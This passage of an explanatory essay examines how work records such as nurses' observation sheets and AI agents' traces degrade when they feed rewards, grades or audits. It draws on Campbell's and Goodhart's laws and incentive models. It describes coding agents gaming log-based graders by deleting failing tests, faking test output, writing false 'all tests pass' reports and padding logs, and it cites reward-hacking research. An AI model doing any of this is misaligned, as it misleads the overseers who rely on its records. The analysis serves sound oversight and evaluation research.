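# Work done for the record when logs feed rewards, grades or audits

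## What a work record is and when it becomes a target

A work record is an account of a task that outlasts the task, such as a nurse's chart, a mechanic's signed inspection sheet or a computer program's log file. People keep records so that others who were not there can find out what happened and carry on the work, settle a dispute or learn from a failure. People also use these records to judge whoever did the work. A hospital may discipline staff over a blank chart, and an AI company may train a model on scores that a program computes from the model's logs. Once something valuable depends on the record, improving the record becomes worthwhile even if the work gets no better, and it is often easier than improving the work. Social scientists have known about this problem for half a century. It now also matters for AI, because software agents carry out long tasks that nobody watches, and people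 judge them largely by their logs.

### A nurse's hourly check and an agent's test run

In intentional rounding, a nurse has to visit every patient on her ward once an hour and sign a sheet each time. English hospitals adopted this routine between 2011 and 2014, after a public inquiry found serious failures of basic care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. *Intentional rounding* (Leamy, Sims and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol. The nurse introduces herself and makes four core checks: the patient's position, personal needs such as the toilet, pain, and whether belongings are within reach. She then looks over the surroundings, asks if there is anything else, says when she will be back and fills in the paperwork. Her signature is supposed to make her feel answerable for the care, and it gives the ward manager something to audit.

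Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to repair a function that miscalculates dates in a program with automatic tests. A second language model then reads the agent's log and gives a point for "ran the tests". Three agents could all earn this point by doing different things. One runs every test, finds two failures, repairs the code and runs the tests again. Another runs a single test file unrelated to dates. The third runs every test, gets a failure and submits the work anyway.

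The ward sheet has much the same weakness. Leamy and colleagues shadowed 39 nurses through 240 rounds on six wards. The nurses documented 206 rounds, or 86%, but for each of the four core checks, the observers saw even part of it done on only 23 to 27% of rounds. On four rounds the nurse filled in the sheet before speaking to the patient.

These numbers need careful interpretation, because a nurse who brought painkillers twenty minutes ago has little reason to ask about pain again, and an observer can miss a glance at where the water jug stands. But the nurses knew that researchers were following them, which would if anything make a round more thorough than usual. Either way, a manager who had only the sheets would have seen 86% of rounds in order and learned almost nothing about how often anyone asked about pain.

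### Work as imagined, prescribed, disclosed and done

*Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) distinguishes work-as-imagined, or how people assume work should go, from work-as-done, or what actually happens. The distinction goes back to French researchers in ergonomics, the study of people at work, in the 1950s.

Hollnagel argues that a gap between the two can arise because instructions assume conditions, such as enough staff, working equipment and enough time, that change from day to day. A gap therefore isn't necessarily a sign of laziness or error. Nobody can write instructions that specify the work completely, though chip factories and drug manufacturers come closer than hospital wards, at considerable cost. The gap also tends to persist when the planner and the worker are different people in different places, because the planner may never find out that the plan was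 wrong.

Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, uses two further categories of work. Work-as-prescribed is the work as set out in rules, procedures and checklists. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) defines work-as-disclosed as what people say or write about work, whether or not they do that work themselves. These accounts differ from the work itself because the speaker may not know the work well, technical detail is hard to put into words, and people fear the consequences of being candid. A patient safety manager in the English health service, writing for Patient Safety Learning, adds that staff under scrutiny will disclose whatever shows them in the best light.

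The hospital's board imagines that a nurse talks with each patient on the ward every hour. The protocol prescribes a list of checks. The nurse does some of them, in an order that suits the patient and the time of day, and signs that the round is complete.

A log is hard to place in this scheme. *Proxies for work-as-done* (Shorrock, 2020) points out that almost every attempt to understand or change work relies on stand-ins for the activity itself. *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes* (Shorrock, 2024) lists nine stand-ins, more than before, with separate entries for work-as-observed, work-as-measured and work-as-disclosed. A log looks like observation because it has times and ticks. In *The importance of understanding work-as-done*, Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023) group organisational documents with observations as data that directly capture practice, and they expect video and organisational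 metrics to let researchers see more of it. That is reasonable for a camera but much less reasonable for a sheet that a worker fills in about her own work, because the sheet contains work-as-disclosed in the format of work-as-measured.

A recent inquest in London had both staff notes and CCTV footage from the same night on a secure mental health ward, where Najib Naagi was a patient. According to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Najib Naagi Prevention of future deaths report* (2026), a member of staff had to look through the panel of his bedroom door every hour, on the half hour, make sure that he was breathing, and then record the observation. The notes had entries for 4.30, 5.30 and 6.30 in the morning. Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's criticism* reports that the footage showed checks at 4.48 and 6.18. There were therefore three entries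 for two checks, and the checks were ninety minutes apart instead of an hour. The coroner found that Naagi died of natural causes, and the trust apologised for the records. The entries fell exactly on the half hour because that was when the checks were due, so they described work-as-prescribed when they were supposed to record work-as-done.

*Work-as-logged* is the work as a reader would reconstruct it from the record alone. It has gaps even when every entry is true. A box for "observed, 5.30" has no room for how long the member of staff looked or whether the patient's chest was moving, so the reader fills in those details from the procedure. Camera footage has gaps too, because it can show a face at the panel but not what that person noticed.

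### Who writes each part of an agent's trace

An AI agent's log, usually called its trace or trajectory, seems more like camera footage than a sheet the worker signs, because software records it during the run. But the agent still writes much of its content.

The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the task and the history of the run so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a file or search the web. The harness carries out the request, adds the returned text to the history and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model writes a final report instead of another tool call.

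| Layer | Who writes it | How far the agent can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model | Completely |
| Tool calls | The model writes the request; the harness executes and copies it | The agent chooses its calls, but normally cannot withdraw one that the harness has logged |
| Returned results | The tool, for example a test program | Indirectly, through the choice of command and through changes to the files that the tool reads |
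| Final report | The model | Completely |
| Harness log (times, exit codes, file changes) | The harness | Through its actions only, unless it has access to the log or to the harness's settings |

The returned results are the layer most likely to mislead a careful reader. Suppose the trace contains the line "42 passed", which the harness copied exactly from the tool's output. The agent may still have deleted the failing test earlier, or run a command that only printed "42 passed". A reader who checks the call above the result will spot the print command at once. The deleted test is harder to find, because the evidence may be a hundred steps back in a list of file changes.

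A final report with the sentence "all tests pass" is weaker evidence than any of this, because the model can write it whether or not a test ever ran. Researchers have measured how often agents' reports go wrong in this way. The harness log is the hardest layer to fake. It can show that the test program ran at 14:02 and ended with an error, but not whether the error influenced what the agent did next.

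### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Even with these gaps, a ward sheet that nobody uses to judge nurses can give a fair picture of the ward. But in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the social psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt the indicator will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

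Campbell treated the corruption of a measure and the corruption of the process it measures as two laws, and the first can happen without the second. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. Officers who put off recording a complaint until they have solved it raise the rate and change little else. But pressure to raise the rate also affected the administration of justice. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, which improved the clearance rate. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who described the practice, believed that many burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

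Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats Campbell's and Goodhart's observations as independent of each other.

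The difference between Goodhart's law and Campbell's law matters for work records, though many people use the names interchangeably. Goodhart's law predicts that the ward manager will no longer be able to tell from signed sheets which patients received care. Campbell's law adds that the care itself may get worse, for instance because the nurse cuts short a visit to a frightened patient to reach the last bed and sign by the hour. With the coding agent, the first problem is that readers of the log can't tell from "ran the tests" whether the run was careful or careless. The second is that the agent spends time on irrelevant tests or deletes a test that would have caught the bug.

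Campbell described his own evidence as predominantly anecdotal. The best of it compares the same indicator under different uses. Total weight and number of items both summarized a Soviet factory's output adequately until planners made them official goals. After that, a nail factory judged by weight would make its largest nails, and one judged by number its smallest. Campbell also compared two different records in a single city, Chicago. The city surrounded its elections with elaborate precautions and its census with few, yet people trusted the census figures more. His explanation, plausible but unproven, was that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

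Strathern's wording also sounds more absolute than the evidence allows. Campbell describes a matter of degree (the more a measure is used, the more pressure it comes under), which we need in order to compare the ways people use a log.

### Reward, grade and audit

The strongest pressure on a work record comes from using it as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, scores each attempt. After every batch of attempts, the training algorithm directly adjusts the parameters of the model that produces the record, so that behaviour which led to high scores becomes more likely. If an easy habit raises the score, training will tend to strengthen it, even if no one wants a better-looking log.

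When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model published in January 2025, it rewarded the model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between prescribed tags. The tags are a feature of the record, but little could go wrong with rewarding them because the company wanted the format itself. A reward for logging "ran the tests" also targets the record, but in that case the developer wants the tests to be run, which the log entry doesn't guarantee.

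People can work under rewards nearly as direct. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught disadvantaged pupils and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. Campbell recounts that the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that test, and strictly speaking they had a point.

A grade feeds back more slowly, because somebody has to act on it. In PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. A language model grades each attempt against a rubric, scoring each criterion separately and then combining the scores. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total. The agent doesn't learn from its grade, but developers keep the models, instructions and harnesses that score well. Over several rounds of selection, a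 habit that raises the grade without improving the work can spread.

Grades for people also depend on a choice of what to count. Campbell cites an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. When the office instead counted people placed in jobs, staff focused on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

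An audit is rarer still. Someone reads a few of the records, often months later and often because something has gone wrong, as the coroner did in the Naagi case. The European Union's AI Act will create many records for this kind of reader. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically log events throughout their lifetime, and other articles require the companies that supply and use them to keep those logs for at least six months. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 amending package delays the start to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

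Even infrequent audits can do harm, because people write with a reader in mind long before one turns up. Strathern argued that audit in the universities did more than monitor and had acquired a life of its own. Auditing a model, by contrast, does not in itself change its parameters. The findings affect models only when someone uses them to train that model or choose its successor, although a model may already have learned in training to behave differently when it expects a reader.

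The same file can also move from one use to another. A company might keep agent logs for a regulator, then start using them as a training signal because they are convenient. The format of the logs would stay the same, but the company could no longer safely assume they were as informative as before.

### Work for the record

*Work for the record* is effort whose purpose is to improve the record, whatever it does for the task. Writing things down does not by itself qualify. A nurse who notes a dose so that the night shift will not repeat it is helping the patient. A useful test is whether the entry would have been different if the work had gone differently, as it would in honest documentation.

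The entries described in another coroner's report, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mahamoud Ali*, fail this test. Ali was supposed to be observed every fifteen minutes. At about 5.40 one afternoon in August 2020, a nurse saw that the board was blank for 5.00, 5.15 and 5.30. She filled in all three as if she had made the checks and recorded that he was asleep, which she would have written whatever he had been doing.

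A busy doctor who forgets an entry or gets a time wrong is making an ordinary recording error, with nothing to gain by it. *Mind the Gap* (Raimann, König and colleagues, 2024) compared a paper tally of the extra doses of sedatives, painkillers and circulatory drugs given in intensive care with 939 digital patient records from earlier years, and found that the digital records left out a great deal. If practice had stayed much the same between the two periods, as the comparison assumes, staff were doing work they got no credit for, the reverse of what the nurse did for Ali. The direction of the inaccuracies is therefore a clue to their cause, because errors made in haste tend to be omissions or to fall in no particular direction, while work done for the record favours whatever the reader wants to see.

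It is only a clue, partly because the wish for a good record may come from someone other than the person writing it. At the inquest into the death of Eliot Harris, a patient in Great Yarmouth, the jury heard of a hospital culture in which staff were "encouraged and expected" to fill in records for checks they had missed. Eastern Daily Press' *Hospital staff 'encouraged' to falsify check-up records, inquest hears* reports that the trust dismissed three staff. The jury accepted that the practice had not caused or contributed to his death.

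Work can be done for the record even when every entry is accurate. A nurse who looks round the door at the scheduled time, sees a shape under a blanket and signs the sheet has made a visit, and an agent that runs an irrelevant test file has run a test. Each entry records something that happened, but the activity took place for the sake of the log. To detect such cases, one has to ask whether the worker would still have done the activity if no one could read the record. For a person, that is a question about motive, and the answer is often mixed. A developer can investigate it in an AI agent without settling whether the agent has motives, by running the same task with the log hidden from the grader, or with the point for testing removed, and counting how often the agent still runs the tests.

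## Why effort moves from the work to the record

A nurse with ten minutes left in her shift can spend them with a patient or on the ward sheets. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard economic model of this kind of choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties when only some are easy to measure. In older models the worker had a single task, so paying more for results produced more work. With several tasks, the payment also affects how the worker divides their attention. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

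### A worked example with two kinds of effort

A much smaller model than theirs is enough to show how this applies to records. Suppose a worker puts effort w into the work itself and effort r into the record alone, and chooses the amounts that maximise

m·w + β(a·w + b·r) − ½(w² + r² + 2γ·w·r)

Here m is how much the worker cares about the work for its own sake. The bracket, a·w + b·r, is the score a reader gives the record. Each unit of real work raises the score by a, because a nurse who has made a check can honestly sign for it, and each unit of polishing the record raises it by b. The worker gains β from each point of score. The remaining part is the burden of effort, which grows faster than effort does.

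γ determines how much the two activities compete. When γ is positive, they are substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one makes each additional unit of effort on the other harder. For example, an hour spent on paperwork makes it harder to find another hour for bedside care.

Now let m = 1, a = 1, b = 1.5 and γ = 0.8, so that polishing earns points 50% faster than working and the two compete strongly. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a ward or in a training run.

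| Weight on the record (β) | Work (w) | Effort on the record alone (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.14 | 2.14 | 0 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| 3.2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 11.25 |

With no reward, the worker does one unit of work because they care about it. A small reward (β = 1) raises this to two units, and the worker still spends no effort on polishing the record.

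The worker starts polishing the record when the first bit of polishing brings more benefit than burden. While r is zero, the worker adds effort to the work until the benefit of one more unit, m + βa, equals the added burden, w. That gives w = 1 + β. The first bit of r would then bring a benefit of βb, or 1.5β, per unit. Its burden would be γw, or 0.8(1 + β), per unit, because polishing makes all the existing work more tiring. Polishing is therefore worthwhile once 1.5β exceeds 0.8 + 0.8β, which happens when β passes 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

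Above that point the worker has to satisfy two conditions: m + βa = w + γr for the work, and βb = r + γw for the record. Solving them gives w = (1 − 0.2β)/0.36 and r = (0.7β − 0.8)/0.36, so every further increase in β reduces the work. At β = 3.2 the worker is back to one unit of work, the amount care alone would have produced, but the score has risen from 1 to 7. At β = 5 the work stops. A manager who saw only the scores would think the scheme was working and might raise β again.

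### Which assumptions drive the result

Real work falls only if γ is larger than a/b, which is two thirds here. If the two activities compete less, say with γ = 0.5, the worker still starts polishing the record but does more real work as well. At β = 5, that worker does three units of work and scores 12, only slightly more than the 11.25 scored by the worker in the table, who did none.

Record-keeping can also make the work easier, as when writing down a dose prompts a nurse to check it. Then γ is negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for rewarding the measurable task is stronger when tasks support each other in this way.

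Doubling m, the worker's care for the work, doubles both the β at which polishing begins and the β at which work stops. If m is zero and the other numbers are unchanged, any reward makes the worker only polish. Making polishing easier lowers both thresholds. If b is 3 instead of 1.5, polishing starts at a β of about 0.36, and the work has stopped by 0.71.

The exact figures depend on the cost terms being squared. The benefit of a small β also depends on the worker being able to put in more effort. Someone already working at full capacity, or an AI agent with a fixed allowance of computing time, can only shift effort from one activity to another.

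Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous or attentive to detail. They assumed that attention is interchangeable between these duties and that the builder is content to work up to some limit without extra pay. A builder on a fixed fee doesn't mind how that attention is divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for speed, the builder will put all of that attention into speed. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best bonus is zero, however accurately the homeowner can measure the finishing date. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered this as one reason incentive pay is rarer than simpler theories predict.

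That argument is strongest when the unmeasured part of the work is essential and the worker does not particularly care about it. Most nurses presumably do care, which is why the smaller model allows a modest reward.

### The same model applied to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI. In their version, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than any concern it has acquired for the developer's real aims. The agent gives each unevaluated aspect only the fraction 1 − λ of the weight the developer would give it, and gives every evaluated aspect more than that fraction. It therefore neglects the unevaluated aspects, and Wang and Huang prove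 that the result is worse for the developer than the best use of the same budget.

Wang and Huang call the loss inevitable, but their proof establishes only its direction and sets no minimum size. If λ is small, the loss may be too small to matter. The proof also assumes that each aspect of quality takes separate effort, so work on an unscored aspect never improves a scored one. They acknowledge that overlap between aspects would weaken the result.

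Their argument about tools matters for anyone who grades logs. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs of tools whose outputs it might combine well or badly, and an agent with twenty has 190. If developers can add checks only roughly in proportion to the number of tools, the share of behaviour they check shrinks towards zero as that number grows. A log grader with one criterion per tool could see that the agent searched and edited a file, but miss that it ignored the search results when making the edit.

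A developer could score the whole run with one overall judgement, but the judge has to read the same log, so a misleading log can raise the score. Wang and Huang object that a single number carries only one dimension of feedback. This argument is weaker than the rest of their case, because a single number that rose and fell exactly with the developer's real aim would cause no distortion.

They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that a sufficiently capable agent will start putting effort into making its output hard to assess. It might, for example, write a log with four hundred pages of plausible steps where forty would do. Such an agent would lower the quality of the evaluation as well as exploit its gaps, and better graders might not keep up.

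### When a scoring rule can bring real improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a score can get people to improve instead of gaming it. In their model, an agent has a fixed amount of effort and cares only about the score. The evaluator can't see the agent's effort, only certain features that result from it, such as marks, and announces a rule for turning them into a score.

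In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and homework marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. When marks rise in proportion to effort, studying raises the grade most as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of it.

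The general result depends on how long cheating and copying take to replace an hour of studying. This student needs 40 minutes of each to avoid losing marks anywhere, 20 minutes more than the studying takes. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each and could use the remaining 12 minutes to raise both marks further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if students can get marks at least as good with less effort by doing something other than studying, no scoring rule can make studying worthwhile, provided that better marks never lower the score. If they can't, a simple weighted sum of the marks is enough. Whether a good rule exists doesn't depend on how much effort a student can put in, although the right weights may.

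A ward sheet or an agent's log is often a single feature. With a = 1 and b = 1.5 in the earlier model, two thirds of a unit of polishing replaces a whole unit of work, so an agent of the kind Kleinberg and Raghavan describe would do no work. Adding a second feature helps if the real work improves both features and no trick does. For the coding agent repairing a date function, a developer could score the logged test runs together with the results of tests the agent can't see. An honest repair tends to do well on both, but padding the log doesn't improve the results of the hidden tests.

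Adding more boxes to the same sheet is much less useful, because a dishonest person can fill them all in within a minute. A long rubric for an agent's log has the same weakness if every criterion depends on text the agent writes.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features, including how efficient each trick is. But developers usually find out about a trick after an agent has used it. The agent may also not fully understand the scoring rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds this possibility, along with more general costs of effort.

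### What it costs to fake an entry

Polishing a record can mean anything from tidying notes to lying. Economists model the lying as falsification that has drawbacks for the person who does it. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) list possible drawbacks: expected fines, damage to reputation, money or technical effort, the discomfort of lying, and the trouble of changing one's behaviour. A nurse who invents an observation faces several of these.

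Lacker and Weinberg gave the early treatment in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (1989). They considered a person who has an uncertain income, shares the risk with someone whose income is secure, and can pay to make their own income look different from what it is. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify is flat across the lowest outcomes, then rises by less than one unit for each unit of income. This contract gives up some of the benefit of sharing risk, because a steeper one would make falsifying worthwhile. They also found that the best contract overall may allow some falsification.

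Whether a reward leads workers to falsify a record depends largely on the downside of telling a very small lie. If even the smallest false entry has a real downside for the worker, a reward too small to outweigh it won't lead to lying. But if the downside starts at nothing and grows gradually with the size of the lie, as when someone rounds 5.37 down to 5.30, any reward will lead to a little dishonesty.

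Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, assumed a gradual cost of this kind for company managers who report their own firm's profits. They proved that pay based on reported profits can't produce both full effort and fully honest reports, so owners have to accept some inflated figures to motivate the manager. A fixed salary would remove the reason to lie, but also much of the reason to work. Research on actual firms only partly fits this. Crocker and Slemrod cite a study by Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew that found accounting fraud was more likely where shares made up more of executives' pay, but also one by Dechow and colleagues that found no link between earnings bonuses and enforcement by the US financial regulator.

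Records with some false entries can still be useful. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best test may set a stricter standard than it needs, so that people who are good enough but fall short of the standard cheat to meet it, while those who aren't good enough would have to falsify too much for cheating to be worthwhile. Suppose that patients are safe if someone checks on them every ninety minutes, and that a hospital demands hourly checks. If nurses are willing to misstate a time by up to half an hour, a nurse who came after eighty minutes will write sixty, but one who came after three hours won't. A completed sheet then contains false times but is still good evidence of safe care. It would be useless to a coroner trying to work out when someone last saw the patient alive, and to set the right interval, the hospital would have to know how far its staff will misstate times.

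Perez-Richet and Skreta found that when falsification takes no effort and carries no risk, a test is informative only if its reader can detect falsification. An AI agent's final report is close to this case. A false "all tests pass" takes almost no effort to write, and the agent has no career to put at risk. Training may have made it reluctant to make false statements, much as people are uncomfortable lying, but rewarding good reports can weaken that reluctance. Comparing the report with the harness log, which is much harder to fake, makes a false report harder to pass off as true.

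### Four variants of Goodhart's law

A log can become a poor guide to the work even if no one shifts effort to it or lies in it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that relying on a measure can break its connection with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a developer has a hundred finished runs by coding agents and keeps the one whose log shows the most careful checking. Some logs look careful because the run was careful, and some because the agent happened to write at length. The chosen run probably benefited from both. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal spread, a log two points above average comes, on average, from a run only one point above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this affects every imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest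 variant to overcome, because a reader who knows how noisy the measure is can discount extreme scores.

In extremal Goodhart, selecting hard on a measure leads to cases outside the range where its link to the goal was observed. Among ordinary runs with two to twenty test commands, more testing may well go with better repairs. But a developer who searches thousands of runs for the highest count could end up with one where the agent got stuck in a loop and ran four hundred test commands. Discounting for noise wouldn't help, because at that extreme the count measures something else.

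The harm from pushing a measure to extremes depends on the size of its largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, and that frequent large gaps favour the strong form. If wordy logs add a point or two at most, the highest scores will still tend to come from good runs. But if one run in ten thousand overwrites its own score, that run will rank first.

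Causal Goodhart happens when the person in charge acts on the measure directly. For example, wards with complete sheets may also give better care, because both depend on having enough nurses. A manager notices the pattern and buys tablets that prevent nurses from ending a shift until they have ticked every box. Every ward then has complete sheets, but staffing stays the same. Even if no one cheats, complete sheets no longer indicate better care, and the nurses might have less time for patients.

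Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, such as a nurse who signs for a check she didn't make or a coding agent that deletes a failing test. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Here the person in charge creates the conflict by attaching a reward to the measure, which β represents in the multitask model. Despite the name "adversarial", the second party doesn't have to be hostile and can be a worker who cares about patients and also about keeping her job.

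### Drift without a plan

Every model so far has a worker who chooses where to put effort. In reinforcement learning, the same shift can occur without the AI system choosing anything, because its attempts at a task vary at random and training strengthens whatever happened in the high-scoring ones.

Suppose that in one run out of a hundred the model happens to write "I verified the fix" without having verified anything, and that the grader, which reads only the log, tends to reward the sentence. If each round of training doubled the odds of that habit, it would appear in about 91 runs out of a hundred after ten rounds. The model would never have to represent the grader or the fact that the sentence is false. Manheim and Garrabrant make a related point when they compare some kinds of selection to evolution, where each generation comes from whatever survived the one before. For example, some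 insects evolved to look like twigs without intending to deceive birds.

This is also why economic models of choice can describe a system that makes no choices. Wang and Huang require only that an agent behave as if it were maximising something. By that standard, β and m summarise how the model behaves after training and don't have to correspond to anything it wants. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly observes that reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting how the score works, often amounts to optimising the objective exactly as specified.

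Experiments with very small models support the idea that this drift requires little sophistication. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained a language model with only 135 million parameters on six toy tasks, such as adding numbers and repeating a phrase exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a high rate of hacking, and it is hard to believe that a model that small was scheming. However, the researchers had adjusted the tasks to produce hacking, so the result shows that drift is possible but doesn't show how common it is in real training.

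Larger models may do something closer to planning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. Repeating lucky accidents wouldn't require this ability, though the ability isn't the same as an intention. Hacks in other environments, or of other kinds, may not depend on it.

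*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that many hacks are deliberate. Some models acknowledged the rules of a game in their written reasoning, dismissed the legitimate options and then cheated. This is fairly strong evidence, to the extent that written reasoning can be trusted. The paper also notes that a model that has hacked once almost always hacks again in the same run. This is weaker evidence of intent, because a habit strengthened by training would also repeat. Work can therefore drift towards the record without intent, but some current models seem to have something like it.

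The nurse who filled in three missed observations for Mahamoud Ali, by contrast, knew that no one had made the checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. She too knew that the record would be false. A person who knowingly makes a false entry can weigh the risk beforehand, feel bad about it, and tell an investigator afterwards which entries are false. Warnings and penalties can therefore deter such a person.

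When a model is being trained, a penalty applies only to the runs where the grader catches the hack. The runs it misses still get the high score, so training keeps reinforcing whatever the model did in them. *Gradient Routing* built this problem into toy tasks where some versions of each hack were undetectable, and penalising the detectable versions failed to suppress the undetectable ones. Asking the model afterwards which of its entries were false may not help either, if it never distinguished them from the true ones.

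## Clinical notes written for courts, payers and auditors

An emergency doctor in the United States sees a man with stomach pain and writes a note. The doctor who takes over that evening will read it to find out where the pain was and what her colleague suspected. The insurer will use it to decide how much to pay. If the man sues, lawyers on both sides will search it for signs that someone considered appendicitis, and an inspector may check that the file contains every required form.

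The doctor who takes over in the evening needs a short note that makes clear what is still uncertain. A defence lawyer would prefer a long list of everything the first doctor ruled out, and an insurer that pays by complexity gives doctors a reason to list every part of the body they examined. The evening doctor, not the writer, has to spend extra time reading what was added for the lawyer or the insurer.

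Payment rules have shaped clinical notes in the United States since 1995, when the federal agency now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced policies that tied payment to documentation. Before then, the record's main purpose was to keep a physician's findings and assessment for later, according to *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, by Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019). Inspectors also add paperwork, and *Voices From the Frontline*, by Alghamdi, Albloushi and colleagues (2026), quotes a nurse in Saudi Arabia on what two accreditation bodies require.

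### Defensive charting

Defensive medicine is care that clinicians give or withhold mainly to avoid lawsuits, complaints or discipline. *Defensive charting* is record-keeping done for the same reasons, as when a nurse writes a long account of a routine conversation because a lawyer might ask about it. Detailed notes are also good practice, so it is the motive that makes them defensive, and a reader usually can't tell the motive from the text alone.

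Many clinicians learn the rule that if something isn't written down, it wasn't done. Two of the nurses in *Voices From the Frontline* stated versions of it. The rule makes leaving a blank risky, because a lawyer can present it as neglect, but it doesn't make a false entry any riskier. People can also easily come to assume the converse, that whatever was written down must have happened. Fear of the rule therefore gives nurses a reason to write more, but not necessarily to provide more care.

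In *Defensive healthcare practice*, Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024) reviewed what clinicians have told researchers about working under this kind of fear. They searched ten databases for qualitative studies published since 2000, screened nearly 17,000 records and kept 17 studies. They coded the findings line by line and grouped them into themes. Ten of the studies concerned childbirth. Seven came from the UK and only one from the United States, the source of most survey research on defensive medicine.

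The change clinicians mentioned most often was more documentation. Many agreed that defensive medicine was widespread, but apart from caesarean sections they could name few treatments they or their colleagues gave for defensive reasons. They were much more definite about paperwork. "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself," one midwife said.

In their review, Lorenc and colleagues found that guidance and performance targets, as well as fear of lawsuits, increased the demand for paperwork. Danish family doctors complained of "limitless, meaningless documentation" the government required for quality appraisal, and they singled out long lists of negative findings as defensive. Few clinicians in the review mentioned a lawsuit or complaint against them, and much of the fear may have come from stories about other people. If so, a cap on damages would leave much of the paperwork in place.

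The review can't establish how much extra text clinicians write. People who volunteer to talk about defensive medicine may have strong views on it, and people in any job commonly complain about paperwork. Some participants said that worrying about complaints against them had improved how they explained things to patients.

In *Defensive Nursing Practices Among Nurses Working in Private Hospitals*, Eren and Demir (2026) surveyed 394 nurses at four private healthcare groups in Türkiye in April 2023. Only seven (1.8%) had ever faced a malpractice lawsuit, but 94.4% said they frequently or always kept medical records "in more detail". About 7% said that, to protect themselves, they frequently or always gave medication they thought unnecessary.

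The 94.4% is weaker evidence of defensive charting than it looks, because the statement mentioned no motive and no baseline. A nurse who took pride in thorough notes would have agreed with it too. The statement about consent forms did include the words "to protect myself from claims of medical malpractice", and about 90% of the nurses said that they frequently or always paid more attention to the forms for that reason. But 83% also said that they spent more time with patients to protect themselves. Fear of a lawsuit might therefore increase the work as well as the record-keeping, as a small reward did in the model with two kinds of effort. All of these answers are self-reported, and the questionnaire went out through hospital managers and internal WhatsApp groups, so the response rate is unknown.

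### Notes checked against the visit itself

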